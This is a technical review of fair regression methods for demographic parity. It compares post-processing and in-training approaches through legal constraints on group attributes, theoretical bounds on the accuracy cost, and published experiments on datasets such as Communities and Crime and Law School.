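In-training methods avoid both problems more easily. They need the sensitive attribute during fitting to measure unfairness, but the finished model can predict from the other features alone. Some post-processing methods can do this too, although in recent theory, including that of Wang and colleagues, the predictor often still takes the group as an input.

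### Where the law restricts the use of group membership

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, which is called disparate treatment. Lenders therefore cannot use race, gender or, with very limited exceptions, age in their decisions, as Franks and Miroshnikov (2025) point out in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*. Regulation B, which implements the act, also generally stops lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as the monitoring data that mortgage lenders must collect. As a result, many lenders lack the group labels they would need to fit a fairness method.

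The barycenter method adjusts scores by group. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

The law is less clear about using group labels only to fit a model. Franks and Miroshnikov, who worked at the US lender Discover, interpret the credit act as also prohibiting protected attributes as inputs during training. Yet their method needs group labels to choose an adjustment.

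In the European Union, insurers may not charge men and women different premiums because of their sex. Directive 2004/113/EC set this rule but let member states make exceptions where sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court of Justice struck down that provision in 2011, with effect from December 2012, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex, provided that they are true risk factors in their own right. For example, a motor insurer may use engine size, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but may not use the driver's size or weight. A pricing model that used a feature only because it revealed the customer's sex would presumably fail this test.

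EU data protection law gives its strictest protection to special categories of data, which include ethnicity, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data in exceptional cases, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the special-category data once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them, so the wording in force may have changed. The provision may let a company use ethnicity labels to fit a fair model, but it does not authorize the company to treat people differently by ethnicity afterwards.

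### Guessing the group

Generali Lince and colleagues report that predictions generally remain unfair when one trains a second model to guess each person's group from the features and then applies the group-aware adjustment as if the guesses were true.

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and a group-blind base model predicts 15 thousand more on average for B than for A. If each person's group were known, raising every prediction in A by 7.5 thousand and lowering every prediction in B by 7.5 thousand would equalize the averages. Now suppose each person's group has to be guessed, and the guess is right for 80% of each group. The other 20% of A have their predictions lowered instead of raised, so A's average rises by only 4.5 thousand. B's average likewise falls by only 4.5 thousand, leaving a gap of 6 thousand. The share of the gap that remains is twice the error rate.

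When one group is small, a classifier can guess people's groups with high accuracy and still fail to make predictions fairer. In the Law School data, a classifier that guesses "white" for everyone is right 84% of the time, but the adjustment then moves everyone's prediction along the same curve and leaves the KS distance unchanged. When Zuo and colleagues ran the barycenter method with guessed groups, the KS distance fell only from 0.376 to 0.267 on Law School and did not fall on COMPAS. However, these figures are weak evidence about the method itself, because their paper prints the method's formula without the term for the person's own group.

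One can also compute the fair prediction for each possible group and average the results, weighted by the person's chance of belonging to each. Franks and Miroshnikov describe this approach and note that it loses the optimality of the group-aware method. Suppose the features divide people into two types, and 80% of A but only 20% of B belong to type 1. Someone of type 1 then has an 80% chance of being in A, so their prediction rises by 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 7.5 = 4.5, while the prediction for someone of type 2 falls by 4.5. The gap shrinks only to 9.6 because averaging makes every correction smaller.

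To close the gap in averages, the correction has to overshoot, moving type 1 up by 12.5 and type 2 down by 12.5. This raises A's average by 7.5 and lowers B's by 7.5. The fifth of B who look like members of A now gain 12.5, and the fifth of A who look like members of B lose 12.5. The mean squared change is 156, compared with 56 with known groups. Franks and Miroshnikov also allowed for overshooting in their experiments, by trying weights above 1 on the averaged correction.

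### The best group-blind predictor

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, worked out what the most accurate group-blind predictor with exact parity looks like, for two groups and squared error. It depends on only two numbers per person, the base prediction and

Δ(x) = P(A | x)/p_A − P(B | x)/p_B

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. (They scale Δ by a constant, which makes no difference to the result.) Δ is positive for people whose features are more common in A, negative for people whose features are more common in B, and zero if the features carry no information about the group.

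Parity holds when Δ averages zero among the people who receive each prediction, which means that A's expected share at every prediction must equal its share of the whole population. Suppose the groups are equally large. One person has a base prediction of 30 and an 87.5% chance of belonging to A, so Δ = 1.5. Three others each have a base prediction of 45 and a 37.5% chance of belonging to A, so Δ = −0.5. The expected number of members of A among the four is two, or half, so all four can receive the same prediction under parity. The shared prediction that adds the least squared error is the average of their base predictions, 41.25.

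The prediction for the person at 30 changes by 11.25, and the other three predictions change by 3.75 each. Predictions change more for people whose features are strongly tied to one group, because those changes improve parity more per unit of error. Someone with Δ = 0 keeps the base prediction.

The hard part is deciding who should balance whom. If the predictor knows the groups, Δ takes only one value in each group, and matching people by rank is best. Without the groups, people differ in both their base prediction and their Δ, so a single ranking no longer settles the matter and the solution has no explicit formula. One has to solve an optimal transport problem, in which matching a person with positive Δ to one with negative Δ costs

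(h₁ − h₂)² / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|)

where h₁ and h₂ are their base predictions. Divol and Gaucher proved that a unique best predictor exists under a mild condition, which corresponds to the no-ties condition of the barycenter method.

They also proved that a group-blind predictor cannot achieve exact parity and preserve the original order within each group, unless the base model is already fair or the features can reveal a person's group with certainty. An adjustment that preserved the order in both groups would convert base predictions to fair ones by rank within each group. Because the predictor cannot tell the groups apart, it would have to use the same conversion for both, which is possible only if the base predictions already had the same distribution in both groups. In the two-type example, a type 1 member of A rises from 35 to 47.5 and overtakes a type 2 member of A, who falls from 45 to 32.5.

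The proof holds however the predictions were produced, so it also applies to models that learned to be fair in training. Divol and Gaucher say that even when a rule forbids using the sensitive attribute, the best group-blind predictor relies on an estimate of it and so implements disparate treatment indirectly. A feature with no bearing on salary, such as membership of a sports club, can change someone's prediction because it is more common in one group. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova saw such effects in simulations in 2018. The correction can also harm a highly qualified member of the disadvantaged group whose features resemble those of the other group.

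When the predictor knows the group, applying a cutoff to the best fair score gives the most accurate fair yes/no rule. Divol and Gaucher showed that without the group, this holds at every cutoff only if the most accurate fair rules are nested, meaning that a strict rule never accepts anyone whom a more lenient rule rejects. They also showed how to construct cases where the rules are not nested. In such cases, the best fair score still satisfies parity at every cutoff, but at some cutoffs a different fair rule would be more accurate.

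Generali Lince and colleagues extended the theory to partial fairness, again for two groups. Their algorithm, FAUST, minimizes the mean squared change in the predictions plus λ times a measure of unfairness. If the measure is the squared Wasserstein distance, everyone moves part of the way. At λ = 1, the person at 30 in the example would move to 37.5 and the three at 45 would move to 42.5. If the measure is total variation, matched people either get the same prediction or keep their original ones, depending on whether the cost of matching them is below λ.

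The same formulas cover a noisy group label, such as a guess based on someone's surname. The algorithm treats the label as one more feature and uses the probability of each group given that label. This is safer than assuming the label is correct, because an uninformative label has no effect.

### When the probabilities are wrong

In practice a model has to estimate each person's chance of belonging to each group. The estimates can be far off for individuals without harming fairness, as long as they are right on average among people who receive the same prediction. Systematic errors, however, can hide a disparity. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and the model estimates that A makes up half of the people with above-median predictions when its true share is 40%. Then 40% of A and 60% of B have above-median predictions, so the KS distance between the two groups' predictions is at least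 0.2, even though the estimates indicate parity.

Taturyan and colleagues bound this effect for their grid-based algorithm in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*. The square root of the sum of squared parity violations exceeds the tolerance by at most an optimization error plus an estimation error. The estimation error is the root-mean-square error of the group probabilities, after dividing each group's error by its share of the population. With two groups and probabilities that are typically off by 0.05, the estimation error is about 0.14 if the groups are equal in size and 0.50 if one is 10% of the population. More unlabeled data reduces the optimization error but not the estimation error. Reducing the estimation error requires data on more people whose groups are known, or a better model of group membership.

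Xian and colleagues left a group-blind version of their private method to future work, and they expect it to face the same difficulty. It would need more data, and its fairness would depend on how accurately a model predicts the group.

### Training a correction instead of a new model

One can also avoid estimating group membership explicitly. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, freeze the base model f and add a correction T(x) to its output. T can be much simpler than the base model, for example a linear regression. For a numeric prediction they choose T to minimize

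average of T(x)² + λ · unfairness(f + T)

The unfairness term can be any penalty that can be used in training, so this is a post-processing method with an in-training objective. T(x)² measures how far the new prediction is from the old one, and computing it requires only features. Computing the penalty requires a sample of people whose groups are known, and also their outcomes if the criterion is equalised odds. Once T is fitted, making predictions requires only features. The sensitive attribute can also be continuous, which Ţifrea and colleagues describe as new for a post-processing method.

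For linear regression, adding the correction afterwards gives the same model as training with the penalty from the start, if the correction is linear in the same features. On the training data, least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature. Any further linear change to the predictions therefore raises the MSE by the mean square of that change, so measuring distance from the base predictions instead of from y changes the objective only by a constant. Ţifrea and colleagues proved this equivalence for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, but they rely on experiments for neural networks and tree ensembles.

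The equivalence means FRAPPÉ is as good as the in-training method it copies, but it doesn't guarantee that either reaches parity. For example, with a penalty on the mean gap, FRAPPÉ equalizes only the groups' averages.

Separating the correction from the base model saves time. Tracing the frontier for one penalty on Adult, a dataset for predicting income from US census records, took 12 minutes instead of 85. It also helps when few people have group labels. A large model trained on both goals at once can overfit the penalty to those few people, and stopping training early to prevent this can reduce its accuracy. FRAPPÉ uses their labels only to fit the small correction.

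Ţifrea and colleagues object to guessing people's groups, partly on ethical grounds, but they still expect the correction T to correlate with the sensitive attribute. On Adult, the correction also varied among people of the same gender, according to marital status and family relationship. They see this as an advantage, since these features help predict income and can preserve accuracy. But it also means that two women with the same base prediction can receive different corrections because only one is married, which may be hard to justify to the one who is worse off.

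Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same design in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, with an adversary supplying the fairness penalty. When the goal is demographic parity, their correction also needs no true outcomes, so a company could adjust a proprietary model without its training labels. They too proved that, for linear regression, the correction exactly matches in-training methods if the fairness penalty is convex, though an adversary's penalty may not be.

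For other models, Eberhard and colleagues bound how much higher the training error can be with the correction than with an equally fair in-training model. The bound is close to zero if the base model's errors are nearly uncorrelated with the difference between the two approaches' adjustments, as they were in the experiments. But the proof assumes that every model reaches the best fit available to it, and it covers only the training data.

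### Editing the weights of a network

Zuo and colleagues change the network itself. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. Their method looks for a matrix close to W that gives the layer's outputs nearly the same averages and covariances in both groups:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the inputs to the second-last layer for each group.
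2. Multiply W by a matrix built from the difference between the groups' covariances, and take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the product. This splits the product into separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The sum of the fourth powers of these values limits how much the covariances of the outputs can differ.
3. Shrink the singular values until that sum is below a chosen limit, and convert the result back into weights.
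4. Do the same for the averages, using the sum of squares.
5. Refit the last layer to the true outcomes to recover some accuracy.

The procedure therefore needs access to the network's weights and a sample with features, groups and outcomes. The edited network predicts from features alone.

The method guarantees exact parity only if the averages and covariances match exactly and the inputs to the edited layer follow a multivariate normal distribution in each group. Inputs to a hidden layer are often not normal, for example because many networks set negative values to zero before passing them on. Another weakness is that the method edits the averages after the covariances and doesn't check that the covariances still match.

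Predictions for two groups can have the same mean and variance and still differ a good deal. For example, a model might predict 30 for half of group A and 50 for the other half, while in group B it predicts 20 for one eighth, 40 for three quarters and 60 for one eighth. Both groups have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, but the KS distance between them is 0.375. A cutoff of 45 selects half of A and only one eighth of B. Zuo and colleagues say that their approach could extend to higher moments, but also matching skewness would not help here, because both distributions are symmetric. In their Law School experiment, the edit reduced the KS distance from 0.376 to only 0.235.

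### Adjustments that a lender can explain

US lenders have to tell applicants which factors led to an adverse decision, so a correction that nobody can explain is of little use to them. Franks and Miroshnikov restrict the adjustment to a form that keeps explanations simple:

f(x) = f*(x) − θ₀ − Σ θⱼ wⱼ(x)

Here f* is the trained model, the wⱼ are functions chosen in advance, and only the numbers θ change. Many explanation methods divide a prediction into contributions from the features. If this division is linear, as with Shapley values, the explanation of the adjusted model is the explanation of f* minus θⱼ times the explanation of each wⱼ. A lender can then compute the explanations of f* and each wⱼ once and combine them to quickly explain every model on the frontier.

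They propose three choices for the functions wⱼ:

- simple functions of single features, such as years of experience or its square;
- the individual trees of a tree ensemble, or fixed combinations of them, so that the adjustment gives some trees more weight and others less;
- the contributions of the features to the original prediction.

To illustrate the last option, suppose the average predicted salary is 40, and one person's prediction is 50 because experience adds 6 and a degree adds 4. Setting θ to 0.5 for the degree halves its contribution, so the prediction becomes 48, explained as +6 for experience and +2 for the degree. If the features' effects depend on each other, interpreting the new contributions this way is only a heuristic.

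The fitting minimizes the prediction loss plus a penalty on the difference between the groups' distributions. Predictions from trees jump as the features change, but they change smoothly with θ, so gradient methods work. The penalty still has to be smooth too. One option uses a smooth surrogate at each cutoff and adds up the differences over a list of thresholds. Another needs no thresholds and compares pairs of predictions, a and a′ from group A and b and b′ from group B:

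2 · average |a − b| − average |a − a′| − average |b − b′|

This is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the salary example it is 12.2 for the base predictions.

Fitting requires features, groups and, in the standard version, outcomes. When Franks and Miroshnikov tested the method on bank marketing data with few people in the protected group, the more flexible adjustments overfitted the outcomes. Using the base model's predictions in place of the outcomes, as FRAPPÉ does, largely fixed this. The method guarantees that the explanations remain easy to compute, but it does not guarantee parity. The best θ within a restricted family may still leave a gap, and gradient descent may not find the best θ because the problem is generally not convex.

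## What does theory say about the accuracy each approach must give up?

Exact demographic parity requires a minimum loss of accuracy. For squared error, a simple formula gives this minimum, which depends on the data and not on the method used to train or adjust the model. Whether a particular method can reach the minimum depends on what the base model has learned and what information the method may use.

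### The price of exact parity

Suppose that group A makes up a share p of the population and that the base model is ideal, meaning as accurate as the features and the group permit. At a given rank, let d be the gap between the two groups' predictions. Under parity, the best common value is their weighted average, which lies (1 − p)d from A's prediction and pd from B's. The mean squared change at that rank is therefore

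p · (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) · p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

Averaging over all ranks gives the price of parity for a group-aware predictor:

added MSE = p(1 − p) · ∫ (Q_A(u) − Q_B(u))² du

The integral is the squared order-2 Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions. In the salary example, the gaps of 10, 15 and 20 have a mean square of 241.7, and a quarter of that is 60.4, as before. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the groups are of equal size, and falls to 0.09 if one group is 10% of the population. With more than two groups, the formula multiplies the squared distance between each pair by the product of their shares and sums over all pairs.

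The mean square of the gaps equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps across ranks. The first term is the error that mean parity alone would add. In the salary example, this term is 56.25, and making the rest of the distributions equal adds only another 4.2.

For normal distributions, the two parts have a familiar form. The prediction at rank u is m + σz(u), where m is the group's mean, σ its standard deviation and z(u) the standard normal value at that rank. The gap is then (m_A − m_B) + (σ_A − σ_B)z(u), and because z has mean 0 and variance 1, the price is

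p(1 − p) · [ (m_A − m_B)² + (σ_A − σ_B)² ]

The difference in means sets a minimum price whatever the shape of the distributions, which makes it possible to estimate the price for the Communities and Crime data. The groups that Chzhen and colleagues compared there, of 970 and 1,024 communities, have mean crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13. An ideal base model's predictions have the same group means as the outcomes, so the means alone force an increase in MSE of about

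0.486 × 0.514 × 0.22² ≈ 0.012

This figure is calculated from the published group means; Chzhen and colleagues do not report it. Because the means are rounded, it could be anywhere from 0.011 to 0.013. Any difference in spread between the groups' predictions would increase it. For example, if the predictions were normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, the total would be about 0.015. That is large for this dataset, where the base models in the same experiments had MSEs between 0.020 and 0.033.

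### Why no training method can beat this price

Let f* be the ideal base model. Replacing f* with another predictor raises the MSE by the mean squared difference between their predictions. Within each group, this difference is at least the squared Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the two predictors' outputs. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* uses these two facts to bound the error of any class of predictors, because neither fact depends on how a predictor is built.

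The bound therefore holds for a network trained against an adversary, the randomised predictor from Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, and a group-blind linear model. Since the barycenter method reaches the bound when it starts from f*, an in-training method can at best match it. Post-processing discards the features once it has the base prediction, which loses no accuracy under squared error if the base prediction is ideal and the method knows the group.

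The argument also covers many weaker fairness requirements. If a requirement concerns only the distribution of predictions in each group, one can replace any predictor that meets it with a post-processed version of f* that has the same distributions and at most the same error. Mean parity is a requirement of this kind, and so is a limit on the KS distance. (If f* gives many people the same prediction, the post-processing may have to be randomised.)

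However, the best adjustment depends on the requirement. In the salary example, suppose the KS distance must fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Changing one prediction in A from 40 to 42.5 and one in B from 45 to 42.5 is enough, and adds 2.1 to the MSE. Mixing the base predictions with the fully fair ones, as Chzhen and Schreuder do, adds at least 4.9 to reach the same distance. An in-training method aimed at the KS distance could therefore be more accurate than their mixtures at the same KS distance, but not more accurate than the best post-processing for that distance.

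Chzhen and Schreuder designed the mixtures for U, a squared-distance measure of unfairness. The mixtures trace the entire fairness–accuracy frontier when unfairness is measured by U, so no in-training method can achieve a better trade-off on that measure. Chzhen and Schreuder add that no comparably simple link between fairness and error is available for the KS distance, because it measures differences in a way largely unrelated to squared error.

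The argument does not cover requirements that depend on more than the distributions of predictions. A ban on using the group restricts the model's inputs, a rule that the final model must be linear restricts its form, and equalised odds depends on the outcomes as well as the predictions. Replacing a predictor with a post-processed version of f* may break any of these requirements, even though the distributions of predictions stay the same.

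### Learning from a limited sample

In practice, the ideal base model has to be estimated, so a fair method loses accuracy to estimation as well as to fairness. Chzhen and Schreuder showed that the error of any estimator that reliably meets their fairness target, measured from f*, is at least the larger of two amounts: the error of learning without a fairness constraint, and the error that fairness would add even with the ideal base model. For a linear model with d features in which K groups differ only by a constant, they found that the first amount is of order σ²(d + K)/n, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of training cases.

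Suppose two equally large groups have a constant pay gap of 15, the noise has a variance of 100, and there are 10 features and 1,000 cases. The learning error is then on the order of 1.2, while requiring parity adds 56.25 to the mean squared error. Collecting more data would reduce the learning error but not the error added by parity.

That still leaves open whether it is best to learn first and adjust afterwards. Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, gives a fairly general answer for group-aware predictors. Fukuchi measures how far an algorithm's predictions are from those of the best fair predictor, so the price of parity itself is not included. The standard is the minimax error, meaning the expected squared distance in the worst case over a family of possible data distributions, for the best algorithm that becomes fair as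 the sample grows. Fukuchi's theorem places this error between two limits:

ordinary error ≤ fair error ≤ C · (L² · average ordinary error in the groups + curve error)

The ordinary error is the minimax error of regression without a fairness constraint. The curve error comes from estimating the functions that convert each group's base predictions into fair ones. L limits how much those functions may stretch or compress the scale of the predictions, and C is a constant.

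The lower limit follows from the case where the groups are identical. The best fair predictor is then the best ordinary predictor, so an algorithm for fair regression also solves ordinary regression and can't do better than the best ordinary algorithm.

The upper limit comes from a post-processing algorithm that trains the best available ordinary regression on half of the data and estimates the conversion curves from the other half. If ordinary regression is harder than estimating the curves, the upper and lower limits shrink at the same rate, so no in-training method can learn faster in the worst case.

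Ordinary regression is usually harder than estimating the conversion curves, because the base model has to learn a function of many features while each curve is a function of one number. With ten features and functions smooth enough to have roughly one derivative, the standard rates, ignoring logarithms, are n^(−1/6) for the regression error and n^(−2/3) for the curve error. Halving the regression error therefore takes 64 times as much data, while halving the curve error takes less than three times as much. An earlier bound of this type, by Chzhen and colleagues, required stronger assumptions and could not show errors shrinking faster than n^(−1/2).

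The theorem establishes optimality only in how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, so an in-training method might still have half the error of post-processing at every sample size. It also assumes that the learner knows nothing in advance about how the groups differ. When ordinary regression is easy, as with a few features and a linear relationship, the curve error may be the larger term, and then the two limits no longer match. Fukuchi also acknowledges that the algorithm's curve estimates may be hard to compute.

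### Predictors that do not use the group

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, derived a limit for group-blind predictors. If a predictor satisfies exact parity, then

RMSE_A + RMSE_B ≥ W₂(outcomes in A, outcomes in B)

where RMSE is the square root of a group's MSE. The proof goes from A's outcomes to A's predictions, then to B's predictions, and finally to B's outcomes. The total distance along this route is at least the direct distance between the outcomes. Parity makes the middle step zero, and each of the others is at most the prediction error in that group. The same proof works for absolute error and other powers of the error, for which the barycenter argument does not hold.

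In the salary example, if the six people earn exactly what the base model predicts, the distance is 15.5. A fair predictor could have an RMSE of about 7.8 in both groups, or 15.5 in one and zero in the other, but its two RMSEs can't sum to less than 15.5. Zhao uses the bound to warn about small groups. Suppose A is 10% of the population and earns 15 less than B at every rank. The fair predictor with the lowest overall MSE raises A's predictions by 13.5 and lowers B's by 1.5. Its MSE is 20 overall, but 182 in A and 2 in B. Zhao therefore recommends judging models by an average of the two groups' errors that gives both groups equal weight.

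The bound applies to total error rather than the error that parity adds, so it is less informative when outcomes are hard to predict. On the crime data, the difference in means makes the distance at least 0.22. A base model with an MSE of 0.020 in both groups has RMSEs that sum to 0.28, so it satisfies the bound even though it is unfair. Zhao's version for noisy data subtracts twice the sum of the best achievable RMSEs from the distance, which gives no positive lower bound here. The barycenter formula still gives an added error of at least 0.012.

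Zhao also notes that the proof allows a separate predictor for each group. The bound therefore applies to group-aware predictors too, so it does not measure how much accuracy a predictor loses when it cannot use the group.

Zhao argues that when outcomes contain no noise, fairness adds less error to a group-blind predictor than to a group-aware one, because the group-blind predictor is less accurate to begin with. This is right when the features reveal nothing about the group. Suppose B earns 10 more than A at every level of skill, and skill is distributed the same way in both groups. A group-blind model based on skill then already satisfies parity, with an MSE of 25. A group-aware model has an MSE of zero, which parity raises to 25.

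But the argument assumes that group-aware and group-blind predictors can do equally well once parity is required, which is not true in general. Suppose salaries are 40, plus or minus 10 for skill, and plus or minus 10 for neighborhood. Groups A and B are equally large, and in both groups half the people in each neighborhood are skilled, but 80% of A and only 20% of B live in the low-paid neighborhood. Salaries depend only on skill and neighborhood, so the ideal base model has no error, whether or not it uses group membership. Parity then adds 60 to the MSE of the best group-aware predictor. A group-blind predictor has to ignore neighborhood and predict 30 or 50 from skill alone, which adds 100.

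Comparing a group-blind in-training method with the barycenter method therefore mixes up the effect of banning group membership as an input to the predictor with the effect of the stage at which fairness is imposed. Divol and Gaucher's best group-blind predictor can be computed from an ideal base prediction and the ideal probabilities of belonging to each group, so in theory neither stage has an advantage under the ban either.

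### When the base model leaves something out

The results so far favor post-processing when the base model is ideal. A real base model may come from a restricted class, such as linear models with few features or small decision trees, and may therefore leave out the features that a fair predictor needs.

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example for equalised odds in classification. The outcome, the group and a single feature each take the value 0 or 1. In one version, the group matches the outcome 90% of the time, the feature matches it 80% of the time, and the group and feature are unrelated among people with the same outcome. The model is linear and may use only one input.

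A model trained for accuracy uses the group as its input, predicts 0.1 or 0.9, and has an MSE of 0.09. An adjustment that uses only this prediction and the group has no information beyond the group, so it must predict 0.5 for everyone to satisfy equalised odds, which gives an MSE of 0.25. A model trained under the constraint uses the feature instead, predicts 0.2 or 0.8, and has an MSE of 0.16. If the group and the feature are right 99% and 98% of the time, the MSE is 0.25 with the adjustment and 0.02 with constrained training.

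Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness generally has to be part of the learning process. They accept Hardt, Price and Srebro's result that, for yes/no outcomes, adjusting an ideal squared-error model gives an optimal classifier. But they find that even an unrestricted base model can fail if it is trained to output only yes or no, because its output no longer shows how likely the outcome is. In the same example, the best such classifier repeats the group. After correction it is wrong half the time, whereas a classifier that repeated the feature would be fair and wrong 20% of the time.

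These numbers do not carry over to demographic parity, because the feature is 1 for 74% of one group and 26% of the other, and a model that used it alone would violate parity. But the same kind of failure can still occur, since a limited model trained for accuracy can use the group, or a proxy for it, and leave out a feature that a fair model could have used.

In a regression version, two equally large groups have average salaries of 30 and 50. Within each group, half of the people are skilled and earn 8 more than the group's average, and the other half earn 8 less. The model is a decision tree with a single split, so it can use either group or skill.

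When trained for accuracy, the tree splits on group and predicts 30 or 50. Every prediction is off by 8, so the MSE is 64, compared with 100 if it split on skill. The barycenter method then moves every prediction to 40, because the tree's predictions don't distinguish skilled people from unskilled ones, and the MSE rises to 164. When trained with a parity constraint, the tree splits on skill and predicts 32 or 48, for an MSE of 100.

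| Method | MSE with one split | MSE with both inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 64 | 0 |
| Base model, then barycenter method | 164 | 100 |
| Training with a parity constraint | 100 | 100 |

With both inputs, the difference disappears, as the theory predicts. Giving the adjustment access to skill when there is only one split would not be enough to remove the difference. FRAPPÉ, for example, keeps its corrected predictions close to the base predictions, which contain no information about skill. The adjustment would also have to learn the value of skill from actual salaries, which is the base model's task.

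Restricted classes can also put in-training methods at a disadvantage. Suppose one feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 in group A and −2, 0 and 2 in group B, and salaries are 40 plus 5 times the feature. A linear model with one slope for both groups and a separate constant for each fits the data perfectly. If training must keep the model in this form and achieve exact parity, the slope has to be zero, since any other slope leaves B's predictions more spread out. Everyone gets 40, and the MSE is 41.7. The barycenter method, which is not tied to a single slope, moves both groups to 32.5, 40 and 47.5, for an MSE of 4.2. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on whether it removes information from the base model or only limits the shape of the final one.

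The consequences of a poor fit are less clear than those of a missing input. Suppose the two-input model from the table learns only half of the effect of skill. It then predicts 26 and 34 in A and 46 and 54 in B, with an MSE of 16. The barycenter method turns these into 36 and 44 in both groups, with an MSE of 116 instead of 100, so the base model's error is added in full. Chzhen and colleagues' bounds and Fukuchi's both allow for such errors. But a constrained model trained on the same data may underestimate skill just as badly, so a poor fit alone is not a reason to prefer in-training. However, the barycenter method keeps the base model's ranking within each group, so there is a reason to prefer in-training if that ranking is wrong and training under the constraint would have produced a better one.

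Even an ideal base model is not enough if the adjustment receives the prediction and nothing else. In the neighborhood example, a skilled person in the low-paid neighborhood and an unskilled one in the high-paid neighborhood both have a prediction of 40, and without their features nobody can tell them apart. Among members of A, 40% have a prediction of 20 and 10% have a prediction of 60, while in B the shares are reversed. Parity then requires treating people at 20 and people at 60 alike, and the best fair choice is to predict 40 for everyone:

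| What the adjustment uses | Added MSE |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction and group | 60 |
| Prediction and features | 100 |
| Prediction only | 200 |

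## What do experiments that compare the two approaches find?

Few experiments compare in-training and post-processing methods on the same regression data, and researchers testing their own post-processing method ran most of these. In these experiments, post-processing usually gets closer to demographic parity, while in-training methods usually have lower error. These results do not show which kind is better, because many methods of both kinds can be adjusted to accept more error in exchange for more fairness.

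### Five datasets and three kinds of base model

Chzhen and colleagues tested their barycenter method in 2020 against five in-training methods. Besides Communities and Crime and Law School, they used three datasets about education:

- In the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (NLSY), the target is a person's grade point average and the sensitive attribute is race.
- Student Performance has the final grades of 649 pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools, with gender as the sensitive attribute.
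- The third has the first-semester grades of 5,000 students at an unnamed university, again with gender. These data are private, so outsiders cannot repeat this part.

They randomly split each dataset into 70% for training and 30% for testing, repeated this 30 times, and averaged the results. The base models were linear regression, kernel regression (which can fit curves) and random forests of 1,000 trees. The table shows the results for random forests, with the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues as the in-training method. Each cell gives the MSE followed by the KS distance, and the last two columns compare post-processing with the reduction.

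| Dataset | Base model | Reduction | Post-processing | MSE | KS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communities and Crime | 0.020, 0.45 | 0.029, 0.13 | 0.033, 0.08 | +14% | −38% |
| Law School | 0.046, 0.11 | 0.050, 0.04 | 0.064, 0.02 | +28% | −50% |
| NLSY | 0.055, 0.55 | 0.065, 0.07 | 0.070, 0.03 | +8% | −57% |
| Student Performance | 3.59, 0.45 | 3.87, 0.07 | 4.18, 0.02 | +8% | −71% |
| University | 1.31, 0.10 | 1.40, 0.02 | 1.49, 0.01 | +6% | −50% |

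On average, post-processing had about 12% more error than the reduction and a KS distance about 53% lower. Chzhen and colleagues emphasize that the gain in fairness is larger than the loss in accuracy, but the two percentages measure different things. A KS distance that is already small can halve without much practical effect. On the university data, the KS distance fell from 0.02 to 0.01, so the largest gap between the groups' selection rates at any cutoff shrank from about two percentage points to about one.

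Neither method had both the lower error and the lower KS distance on any of the five datasets. The reduction may have stopped earlier on much the same frontier. On the crime data, it achieved 86% of the other method's fall in KS distance with 69% of the added error. Any frontier where the first improvements in KS distance add less error than later ones would produce figures like these.

The crime results also fit the theory. Because the groups' mean crime rates differ, exact parity must add at least about 0.012 to the MSE of an ideal base model. Post-processing added 0.013, and the reduction added only 0.009. If the random forest was close to ideal, the reduction must have left some unfairness in place to add so little.

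The Law School results are harder to explain. The base model had a KS distance of only 0.11, so parity should have added little error. If the predictions in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, that distance would correspond to a gap of 0.028 between the groups' averages, and closing it would add about 0.0001 to the MSE. Even in the most extreme case, with gaps as wide as the whole scale from 0 to 1, parity would add less than 0.015 to the MSE of an ideal base model. Post-processing added 0.018. Most of that increase probably has some other cause, so the 28% in the table is a poor guide to how much error parity adds. Without Law School, the average extra error compared with the reduction falls to about 9%.

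### Why the two methods stopped at different points

The barycenter method always targets exact parity, whereas the reduction enforces parity only to within a slack that the user sets. A smaller slack would have made the reduction's predictions fairer but less accurate.

Post-processing could also have been relaxed by mixing the original and fair predictions, as Chzhen and Schreuder do, but the experiments did not include such mixtures. By their formula, a mixture that gives the original predictions a weight of about 17% would add 0.009 to the MSE on the crime data, as much as the reduction adds. The mixture's KS distance could then be compared directly with the reduction's 0.13.

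The rule for choosing settings also affects the results. Chzhen and colleagues shortlisted all settings whose cross-validation error was within 10% of the lowest, then picked the one with the smallest KS distance. Shortlisting by error favors a method's more accurate settings, which matters most when the settings control how much fairness the method enforces. With a margin of 30% instead of 10%, such a method could have been fairer and less accurate.

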